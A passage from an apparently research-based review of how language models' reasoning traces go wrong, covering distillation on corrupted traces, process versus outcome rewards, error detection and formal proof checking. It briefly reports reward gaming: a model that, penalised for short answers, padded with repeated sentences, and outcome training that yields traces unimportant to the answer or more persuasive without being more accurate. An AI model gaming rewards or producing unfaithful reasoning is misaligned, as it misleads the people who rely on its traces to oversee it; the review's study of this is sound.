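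Li and colleagues damaged the content by replacing digits at random, removing sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but", or using the same number of traces with wrong answers. To damage the structure, they first had a language model divide each trace into steps, starting a new step wherever the reasoning changed course, e.g. to check a result or try another approach. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. They trained a separate student on each version.

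| Training traces | Average score on four maths benchmarks, by share changed |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
| "Wait" sentences removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (100%) |
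| Steps replaced by foreign ones | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (100%) |

Student models trained on wrong answers, or on traces with 70% of the digits replaced, still gained more than half of the 9.6 points that correct traces added. Shuffling all the steps removed the whole gain, and replacing every step left the student 12 points worse than before training.

The students also learned structural faults from their training traces and repeated them on new problems, as the hypothesis predicts. Over 92% of responses from students trained on shuffled steps opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on foreign steps wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or proposed a different approach without having tried one.

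The comparison between structure and content is weaker because a share of steps has no obvious equivalent in digits, and the ranking depends on which shares one compares. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score to 62.3, about the same as replacing 70% of the digits (62.0). But replacing every digit lowered it to 2.7, far below the score for any structural change.

A little arithmetic suggests why the score collapses between 70% and 100%. Suppose the correct digit at some point is 4. With 70% replacement, it stays in place 30% of the time and returns by chance another 7% of the time, so it is right in 37% of cases. An equation with five digits, such as 20 − 12 = 8, survives with probability

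0.37⁵ ≈ 0.007,

so nearly all such equations are damaged. But each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time, which leaves the right digit as the most common by far. Over thousands of traces, the student can learn it through the noise. With 100% replacement, all ten digits are equally likely and there is nothing to learn. The result at 70% therefore shows that a student can learn from noisy content. It doesn't show that correct content is unnecessary.

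The two experiments may also have treated the written solution at the end of each trace differently. Li and colleagues left it intact when they damaged the structure, but they don't say they did so when they scrambled the digits. If they scrambled the solutions' digits too, part of the collapse comes from teaching the student to write random answers.

Deleting or replacing steps also changes content, because the student no longer sees the calculations that the problem needs. Shuffling changes only the order, and it did the least harm of the three when applied to all the steps. Small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave a lower score than removing all of them, which is probably noise. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more right answer on it raises the average by 0.8 points. The gap between shuffling all the steps and replacing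 70% of the digits (5.9 points) is larger than that noise, but it compares an extreme change with a moderate one.

### How much false content a student tolerates

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with wrong answers on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained four student models on each set, using two training objectives. On maths benchmarks, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. On science, general reasoning and coding, the two groups differed by about one percentage point on average.

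In one of the wrong traces, the model has to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. It uses the key to the problem, cancelling each numerator with the next denominator, but starts one term too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. In this report's terms, the trace has one content fault followed by inherited errors. A student can learn the cancelling trick just as well from it as from a correct trace.

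Yu and colleagues propose that distillation mainly teaches patterns of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, and that the student applies them to facts it already knows. Two further results support this. Students trained on wrong solutions did not repeat the errors when tested on the same problems. Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on right answers. Two larger models were also trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Their gains on new problems were similar to those from training on a random set, although the easier problems could have supplied few new facts.

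None of Yu and colleagues' training sets has damaged structure, so their study can't show that intact structure makes the wrong traces useful. They acknowledge that many of the wrong traces are nearly correct, with a late arithmetic slip or a wrong index, and that their conclusion applies best to isolated faults.

A trace's final answer is also a poor guide to whether its reasoning is sound. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, inspected ten traces from Gemma-2-27B that reached the right answer and judged four of them fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the four-course programmes that include English and at least one of two maths courses, with the rest chosen from three other subjects. The trace counts the programmes with both maths courses three times, gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and omits the programmes with only one. The correct count is also 9, because there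 are three programmes with both maths courses and three with each maths course alone.

Chandra and colleagues then tested much worse content. They had a model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with traces that had correct answers. They trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures, and it scored as follows on competition problems.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Accuracy |
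|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the model scored 12% when it answered without examples. Training on invented mathematics therefore made it worse, even though the traces were fluent and looked like ordinary solutions. Some of the harm may come from structural faults, since a fabricated lemma often comes with an argument that doesn't follow. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that content hardly matters.

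They also offer a rival explanation for why student models can learn from flawed traces. Students learn more easily from text that resembles their own, and model-written traces resemble it more than human solutions do. Training on traces with wrong answers scored 2 points higher on this test than training on correct human solutions, and having a model paraphrase the human solutions raised the score from 17% to 20%. Structural damage could then be harmful partly because shuffled traces are unlike anything the student would write. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because scrambled digits are also unusual text and did less harm, and because the student found the thoroughly flawed traces as easy to predict at the start of training as the good ones.

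In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) avoid the problem of unequal doses by changing one equation in each selected trace and carrying the wrong value through to the end. The student was OLMo-2-1B, the problems came from GSM8K, and the errors were of six types. Two are content faults: an arithmetic slip and a number that appears nowhere in the problem. The other four are a wrong operation, a valid number in the wrong place, an unnecessary operation and a missing one. These are closer to structural faults, because the equation can be true but doesn't do what the problem requires.

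All six types of damage lowered accuracy steadily as the share of damaged traces rose. Invented numbers lowered it more slowly than the others, but content faults as a group did not differ clearly from structural ones. On average, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean traces to 13.8% when every trace was damaged, although later reinforcement learning restored it. That average overstates the harm from faulty steps because it includes the students that did worst, which were trained on correct traces with only the final answer changed.

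The contrast with the earlier results may come from how far an error spreads. A 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in training data but few errors that corrupt every later step. Misra and colleagues introduced errors that were designed to spread, and changing the first equation did more harm than changing the last. These errors may also be easier to learn, since a student can learn to multiply where it should divide if every trace does so, but it can't learn to imitate a random digit. This would explain why invented numbers did less harm, though arithmetic slips are also random and didn't do less harm. The student's size could also matter, since it had about a thirtieth as many parameters as the one Li and colleagues trained.

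Other experiments show even more clearly that a trace can be useful without being true. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes question-answering models that did better when trained on incorrect traces with correct answers than when trained on correct traces. In the iGSM study and the maze experiments of *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace.

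### Writing a trace and reading one

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* that models usually don't struggle to answer a question from a shuffled trace, even if shuffled steps make poor training data. They had three models write traces normally, then altered the traces and gave them back. The prompt ended with words such as "Thus, the answer is", so the model had to answer at once instead of reasoning again.

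| Model | AIME 2025 (maths) | CodeElo (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 55.9 → 46.3 | 58.1 → 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 90.9 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 63.5 → 61.0 | 78.8 → 78.8 |

The table gives accuracy before and after shuffling the lines of the trace. Chen and colleagues' summary, a loss of less than half a point, holds for the maths problems but not for programming, where OLMo lost 9.6 points. A likely reason is that a maths trace usually contains the final answer, while a program still has to be put together from the parts.

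Copying the answer explains only part of the models' success. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's maths traces, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so order mattered little even when the model had to recover the answer from the other numbers. The numbers themselves were essential, since masking every digit reduced accuracy to zero, whereas masking all the letters raised it to 96.0%.

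This doesn't contradict the distillation results, because reading and writing a trace are different tasks. A shuffled version of the sound trace might be "20 − 12 = 8. The change is 8 dollars. 4 × 3 = 12. Each pen costs 3 dollars." A model reading this can see all four sentences, so it can find the 8, or connect the 12 to the 20, wherever they appear. But a model writing it has to produce "20 − 12" before it has written the step that gives the 12. If it learns to write in this order, it can't use earlier steps to work out later ones, so it has to do the calculation without them or guess.

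Chen and colleagues also shuffled traces that a model had written in order, so the calculations had already been done. Their experiment therefore measures how a finished trace is used. As they acknowledge, it can't show whether a model could have produced the same calculations in a different order.

### Missing knowledge and lost track

The training experiments show which faults a student model learns from its examples, but not why a trained model commits a particular fault on a new question. To find out why, researchers have to trace faults in ordinary output to missing knowledge or bad inference, and there is much less evidence of this kind.

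The obvious first step is to classify the errors. *ReasoningLens* (2026), a tool for auditing long traces, has a separate category for knowledge errors, which covers wrong recall, outdated information and incorrect definitions. The LSR-Ben results described earlier fit the hypothesis, since logical errors dominated in logic problems but made up less than half of first errors in the sciences, where the questions require more outside knowledge. But such counts are less reliable for long traces. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that, in traces of more than 10,000 tokens, a strong model often attributed the error to an approach that the trace had already abandoned. When given many error types to choose from, the model often swapped the labels between runs.

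A better method is to hold the required knowledge constant and make the problem longer. The iGSM problems allow this because they require no outside facts. Among the small model's right answers, the number of traces with a step that used the wrong quantities rose from 19 at 15 operations to 377 at 23. This supports the idea that structural faults come from the model losing track of the problem.

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) varies both knowledge and depth, using logical operators such as AND and XOR alongside operators with invented names. GPT-4o was 99.5% accurate on both kinds, but used 141 tokens for familiar operators and 343 for invented ones. At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in which every step was correct but the stated answer was wrong, and it corrected all 31 in a follow-up test. The paper calls these content failures, but under the definitions used here they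 are structural, because the answer doesn't follow from the steps. Missing knowledge can't explain them, since the model had written out everything it needed.

The same paper reports a different failure at depth 2, where models answered tersely instead of working through the problem. Scaffolding the reasoning raised accuracy by 62 percentage points at depth 2, but by only 8 to 30 points at depth 7. So even failures that involve no missing facts seem to have more than one cause.

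*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* tests whether uncertainty about the answer is another possible cause. Giving models the correct answer did not consistently improve their traces or their ability to find errors in other traces. The paper concludes that the problem lies in the structure of the reasoning. That goes too far, because a model can know an answer without knowing the facts that lead to it. For example, a model given the answer that Ana gets 8 dollars back can still misread the price of a pen.

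Researchers have also looked for separate causes inside the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to predict whether a trace was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.79 after the first step alone. Yet the models' confidence ratings were nearly as high for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). Earlier researchers had managed to edit facts stored in models, but Yuan and colleagues could not use the classifier's signal to correct the errors. They infer that models represent reasoning errors differently from factual knowledge. But the classifier was trained to predict only whether a trace was correct, so it may respond to a wrong fact as readily as to a non sequitur.

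*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses classifiers to recognise different reasoning operations from the internal state of Qwen3-8B. The classifiers worked only somewhat less well on traces with factual errors, which suggests that the model can carry out a familiar kind of step on false content. This evidence has a similar limitation, because the paper counts invalid logical steps as factual errors and so mixes the two kinds of fault that the hypothesis separates.

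Structural and content faults occur partly independently in ordinary model output. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) scores steps in GSM8K solutions for relevance, coherence and correctness. In solutions with a wrong answer, relevance and coherence were higher on average than correctness, so models more often wrote false steps that fit the solution than incoherent ones. Among solutions with at least one incorrect step, those that stayed relevant and coherent throughout were more than twice as likely to reach the right answer. These results are compatible with separate causes, but a single cause could also produce them if it affected correctness first and coherence only on harder problems.

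The hypothesis is therefore partly right. Models learn disordered and irrelevant reasoning from their examples, and they can learn useful patterns from traces with isolated false statements. But systematic false content also damages learning, and some structural faults in examples do little harm. Missing knowledge and long chains of steps seem to produce different faults on new questions, although the evidence comes mostly from artificial problems.

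The flaws in training data that harm learning also aren't necessarily the cause of a model's later faults. The iGSM model saw only valid traces in training and still connected the wrong quantities on long problems, so a model can make structural errors without having seen them in training. Conversely, Yu and colleagues' students saw thousands of wrong solutions and mostly did not repeat them. Developers therefore can't conclude from a non sequitur in a trace that the training data contained non sequiturs, or from a false number that the model lacked the fact.

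## Do they need different fixes?

Developers can try to reduce content faults by giving a model correct facts or a calculator, and structural faults by checking or rewarding the connections between steps. If the two kinds of fault are largely separate, a remedy for one should do little for the other. Few experiments measure both kinds before and after a remedy, so this is hard to test. When researchers rewarded a very small model for correct calculations, its answers improved but its traces contradicted themselves more. Conversely, a formal proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

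### Feedback on answers and on steps

In the best-known comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Outcome-based feedback depends only on the final answer, while process-based feedback depends on the steps.

In the outcome-based version, the model started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The team kept the solutions with right answers, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. In the simplest process-based version, the model learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

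The team also trained two checkers to choose among solutions. The outcome checker learned from labels that marked every step of a solution as correct if the final answer was right. The process checker learned from 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

Annotators examined 200 solutions with right answers from each model to estimate the trace error rate. The table gives the average over raters. The lower figure in brackets counts an error only if both raters found it, and the higher figure counts it if either did.

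| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Right answers only | Outcome checker | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Outcome checker | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
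| Human solutions, then right answers | Outcome checker | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions | Process checker | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Outcome checker's scores | Outcome checker | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then outcome checker's scores | Outcome checker | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then process checker's scores | Process checker | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Training on right answers alone produced almost as few wrong answers as imitating human solutions, but its lowest trace error rate was 12.4%, compared with 3.4% to 3.8% for the best methods. The raters disagreed so much that the ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

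Uesato and colleagues conclude that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error rate. But in their table, a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7% with the outcome checker. The 12.4% therefore applies only to models trained on final answers without first training on human-written steps.

Surprisingly, the outcome checker agreed with human labels on 85% of steps, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer and comparing. For example, a checker can detect the error "4 × 3 = 11" in the problem about Ana's pens without solving the whole problem. They warn that this may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, as in mathematics. Later results support the warning, since the Qwen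 team's checker trained on Math-Shepherd's labels missed nearly all the wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

The trace error rate combines both kinds of fault, so these results can't show which kind the better methods reduced. In one example, the model must work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day. It then correctly multiplies by 2 to get 12, but justifies this step with the absurd statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

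### What answer-only rewards do to a trace

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) report that outcome-based training makes reasoning more locally coherent but doesn't necessarily make solutions valid. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. GPT-4o then translated each response into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, and tagged any false premises, false rules, calculator errors and format errors. They counted a response as coherent if it had no tags.

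This idea of coherence is broader than the one used here, because it also counts false premises and calculator errors, which are content faults. The false-rule tag covers most structural faults. In one example, Alice pays 54,000 dollars for 3,600 acorns, and the model states a price of 15 dollars each without showing the division. This unsupported jump gets the tag "false rule". Another response states that a third of 9 is 4, which is tagged as a calculator error. A response with either tag counts as incoherent.

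The evidence for the claim is weak. Samineni and colleagues count coherence only when the answer is right. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% before training, but the earlier figure had to be 0% because the untrained model got none of those problems right. For the same reason, the measure can't detect better coherence in wrong solutions. On problems that both models solved, which allow a fairer comparison, coherence also rose after training, to as much as 96%. However, GPT-4o's tags were only 57.8% accurate on a human-labelled test set. Half of that set had no errors, so a tagger that never reported an error would have scored 50%.

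Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured what they call sufficiency. A program removes the answer from the trace, and a second model predicts the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace is sufficient if the two predictions match.

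In the even-number trace, the remaining text is "4 × 3 = 12. 12 is even, so the change is". The second model can't work out the change from this because the trace leaves out the 20-dollar note. It can when it also has the question, so its two predictions differ and the trace fails. Sufficiency is therefore sensitive to missing premises, but it isn't purely structural. The misread-price trace could fail too, because the second model might answer 12 dollars without the question and 8 dollars with it.

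Training generally raised accuracy, but sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where traces ended up insufficient and unimportant to the model's answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model had apparently learned to solve those tasks without the trace, so rewarding only the answer did not encourage good traces.

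*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. The team trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. They rewarded the right choice and the right format, and the model reached 72.7% accuracy but stopped writing reasoning partway through training. When they penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences and then answered.

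The problem went away when the model was trained on a small set of written explanations before reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 71.4% and the traces stayed coherent. But a second reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the same explanations, reached the same accuracy with much worse traces. The traces shrank to superficial reasons, such as one idea being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues judged the traces by reading them and did not score them. Still, two models with equal accuracy and very different reasoning illustrate how little a reward for correct answers controls the reasoning behind them.

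### When other models agree with a trace

Outcome-based training can also make a trace more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models on medical calculations, rewarding right answers. They removed explicit answers from the models' traces, gave the traces to five other models, and measured how often those models agreed with one another and were right.

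| Model that wrote the traces | Agreement among readers | Accuracy of readers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.25 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.44 |

After training, the DeepSeek model's traces led readers to the same answer much more often, but did not lead them to the right answer more often. Llama's traces improved on both measures, so this kind of training does not always improve one without the other.

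Pal and colleagues call the agreement "consistency", which is different from coherence between steps. Five models that read "Each pen costs 2 dollars" and the steps after it might all answer 12 dollars, agreeing perfectly because of the content fault. Models could also agree fully after reading a disordered trace if it contained all the necessary numbers, since they can often use shuffled traces.

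People may respond in a similar way. In a survey of 15 computer science and healthcare researchers, ratings for clarity and ease of following tracked consistency more closely than they tracked accuracy. The survey compared only four sets of explanations, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that training a model to produce traces readers like could make the traces seem better structured without removing false statements.

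### Remedies aimed at content

A calculator is the simplest remedy for content errors, but it prevents only some of them. The DeepMind models could use one at any point, yet their trace error rates ranged up to 19.8%. A calculator prevents "4 × 3 = 11" but not a misread price, and it doesn't catch a trace that correctly states 4 × 3 = 12 and then appeals to 12 being even. It would also have little effect on the inequality proofs described earlier, where most faults were logical gaps.

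Retrieval supplies facts that a model lacks, but the model still has to use them correctly. *FaithRL* (2026) therefore rewards individual steps and tracks the share that the evidence strictly supports. This share rose substantially during training, while standard outcome-based training did not meaningfully improve it. The paper calls this property faithfulness, but in this report's terms it is groundedness. A higher share of supported steps doesn't guarantee a better argument, because the supported facts can be irrelevant to the question.

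*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to separate the two kinds of fault, in this case for questions about images. Wang, Guan and colleagues point out that when an ordinary step checker gives a low score, the model may have reasoned badly or the checker may have misread the image. They check the model's reading of the image separately from its inferences.

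Suppose Ana's question comes with a photograph of a price tag. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes its solution and lists the visual fact that each step relies on, such as "the tag shows 2 dollars". Steps that don't depend on the image have no entry.
2. A second model extracts facts from the image independently, such as "the tag shows 3 dollars".
3. A program gives each listed fact a support score between 0 and 1. The geometric mean of these scores is the reliability r of the whole solution.
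4. A step checker gives each step a reward between −1 and 1. For steps that depend on the image, the program multiplies the reward by

α(r) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(r − τ)]),

where τ is a threshold and β controls how sharply α rises around it. The geometric mean makes one bad reading count heavily. If the support scores are 1, 1 and 0.01, r is about 0.22, while an ordinary average would be 0.67. The reward for the misread price then moves towards 0, which is neutral, and "20 − 8 = 12" keeps its full reward for correct arithmetic.

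On a benchmark of labelled steps, the full system had an F1 score of 67.5, which fell to 62.1 without the extracted facts. Adding the method to six existing judges improved their overall scores by 0.7 to 6.9 points. These gains more likely came from the extracted facts, which the judges also received as evidence, than from the multiplication. α is always positive, so multiplying by it can't turn a positive reward negative, and the benchmark test depends only on the sign. The result therefore shows that better visual information helps a judge, but it is not good evidence for scoring premises and logic separately.

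The size of a reward does matter when a checker chooses among eight solutions. For the largest of three models, the new system raised accuracy from 45.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.7% for an earlier checker. For the smallest, it was hardly better than the earlier checker (41.7% against 41.4%). The two checkers were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication either.

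The multiplication shrinks negative rewards as well as positive ones, so a bad inference about an image gets a lighter penalty when the model has also misread the image. Because r is a single number for the whole solution, one misread label also reduces the credit for every other reading, including correct ones.

### Remedies aimed at structure

The deductive checks described earlier can reject a step that doesn't follow, and a developer can then discard the trace or have the model try again. These checks don't remove false premises.

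Developers can also reward structure during training. Yu and colleagues added rewards for sufficiency and for how much the trace affects the model's own answer. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched that of answer-only training. A small amount of supervised training on good traces beforehand had a similar benefit, which Mule and colleagues also found.

Adding rewards together doesn't always work. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewards for faithfulness and correctness conflicted. With the combined reward, faithfulness rose more slowly than when it was rewarded alone, and correctness stagnated. The two papers used rewards for different properties, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a reward for better traces will leave accuracy unchanged.

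The experiment in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) comes closest to moving the two kinds of fault in opposite directions. It used the same half-billion-parameter model and problems as Samineni and colleagues, but varied the reward. One version rewarded only the final answer, while another rewarded the share of steps whose calculation matched the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. The second is a process reward, but it checks content, because a step earns credit for its number and not for its connection to earlier steps.

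| Reward | Right answers | Traces without structural faults | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

The step reward produced the most correct answers but the fewest well-formed traces. When GPT-4o classified the errors, contradictions and other structural inconsistencies were common after training on steps, while faulty derivations and arithmetic errors were common after training on answers. Palandye and colleagues think the longer traces cause the inconsistencies, because they leave more room for steps that look reasonable alone but conflict with one another.

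The result is suggestive, but the experiment was small. Each version is a single training run, and every column except the first covers only 45 questions, so 22% is 10 traces and 40% is 18. The share of matching steps was also lower after training on steps, so the reward didn't clearly improve even the property it targeted. The paper's abstract reports more valid steps and more accurate lengths for this version, but its table shows the opposite. The mixed reward had the best traces and nearly the best accuracy. If that holds up, a small reward for reaching the right answer, rather than a structural check, remedied the extra structural faults.

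### One method for all four criteria

Some training methods improve everything a little. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, propose one called CoVRL for questions whose answers a program can't easily check. During training, the model writes about half of its traces from the question alone and the other half after seeing the correct answer. The method is based on the inequality

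log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)),

where x is the question, y the correct answer, z a trace, and q the mixture from which the training traces come. The first term on the right rewards traces that make the correct answer likely. Alone, it would favour a trace that simply states the answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the traces that the model would write without knowing the answer. Subtracting it discourages reasoning that only makes sense in hindsight.

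Across nine benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. When Wen and colleagues reduced the weight of the second term to 0.1, average accuracy fell to 27.4%, lower than before training. They attribute the drop to unstable training and a growing mismatch between the two ways of writing traces.

Three LLM judges then scored traces for 100 questions on Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria, from 1 to 5.

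| Judge | Factuality | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2.56 → 2.79 | 2.82 → 3.01 | 3.72 → 3.77 | 2.68 → 2.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 → 2.72 | 2.73 → 2.83 | 3.83 → 3.87 | 2.90 → 3.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.76 → 3.01 | 2.69 → 2.87 | 3.16 → 3.26 | 2.48 → 2.85 |

Every score rose, but coherence rose least with all three judges. This is only a slight sign that coherence responds differently from the other criteria, because it also started highest and had less room to improve. For coherence, the judges assessed whether earlier steps supported each step, but elsewhere in the paper the word means that the trace agrees with the final answer.

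The gains don't show that one fix works for both kinds of fault. The trained model also gave more right answers, and a judge may score the whole trace more generously when it ends in a right answer. The table compares CoVRL only with the untrained model, so ordinary outcome-based training might have produced similar gains.

### Finding an error and correcting it

A fix applied after the trace is written may not need to distinguish between kinds of fault. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated finding a mistake from correcting it. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, and each trace has a label for the first logical error. In one trace, the model sorts four words alphabetically but drops "hypochlorite" from the list halfway through.

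People found these errors easily, and they agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.979). GPT-4, the best of five language models, found the right location only 52.9% of the time. But when Tyen and colleagues gave a model the location of the first mistake, without describing the fault, and had it continue from there, its answers improved on all five tasks. A small classifier they trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model.

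Newer models are much better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. It compared o3's results with GPT-4's from a prompt that asks where the error is in the whole trace. GPT-4 had done better on most tasks when it judged one step at a time, so the table also gives GPT-4's best result from any prompt.

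| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

The improvement is large on brackets and arithmetic but almost disappears on shuffled objects once GPT-4 has a better prompt. A comparison of two versions of Qwen3-30B suggests that training for long reasoning helps more with some errors than with others. The reasoning version found 76.8% of errors in logical deduction, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary version, but the two were nearly equal on arithmetic (76.4% and 76.0%) and on shuffled objects, which involves no arithmetic. The difference therefore doesn't match the distinction between structure and content.

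The same team tested whether models can recover from faults in their own traces. They stopped each trace at one of five points and altered it. Some alterations added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Others replaced a step with the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic, which is a structural fault. The model then wrote eight continuations of each altered trace, and the team counted a recovery if at least five reached the right answer.

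The nine models generally recovered from every kind of alteration, and larger models did so more reliably. Early alterations did more harm than late ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", and the trace sometimes became more than three times as long. Paraphrasing a correct trace without changing its meaning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy.

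Checking and starting again therefore helps with both kinds of fault, at least on these problems. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, so they could often recover by ignoring the fault and solving the problem again. The results don't show that a model can recover when it lacks a fact it needs. In that case, doubting its reasoning more may not help, and the model may need a calculator or a source.

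### What a proof checker leaves open

Formal proof is the most complete remedy for structural faults. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Unlike an LLM judge's verdict, the program's can't be affected by fluent wording or a believable conclusion. In a formal version of the even-number trace, the checker would not accept the fact that 12 is even as proof that 20 − 12 = 8, and would require a valid derivation.

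The proof checker also catches some content faults, because a false lemma such as 4 × 3 = 11 has no proof unless the assumptions are contradictory. But the checker has no access to the question in ordinary language. If a model misreads the price and states the theorem as 20 − 4 × 2 = 12, the checker will accept a correct proof of it, even though 12 is the wrong amount of change for Ana.

Misstatements can be subtler than this. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 12 equals 0. If Ana tried to pay for the four pens with a 10-dollar note, a theorem stating that her change is 0 dollars would pass, although she is 2 dollars short. The definition is legitimate, but it isn't the subtraction a shopkeeper uses.

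A proof checker would have caught the gap in the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the argument for one necessary case, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, and the theorem held.

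In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a major early step towards the classification. Readers don't have to verify each step of that proof, but a person or another model still has to compare the formal text with the original to confirm that the definitions and final statement mean what mathematicians intend. This comparison is a test of groundedness. It is much less work than checking the whole proof by hand, but a mistake in it would make the result misleading even if the program had checked every step correctly.

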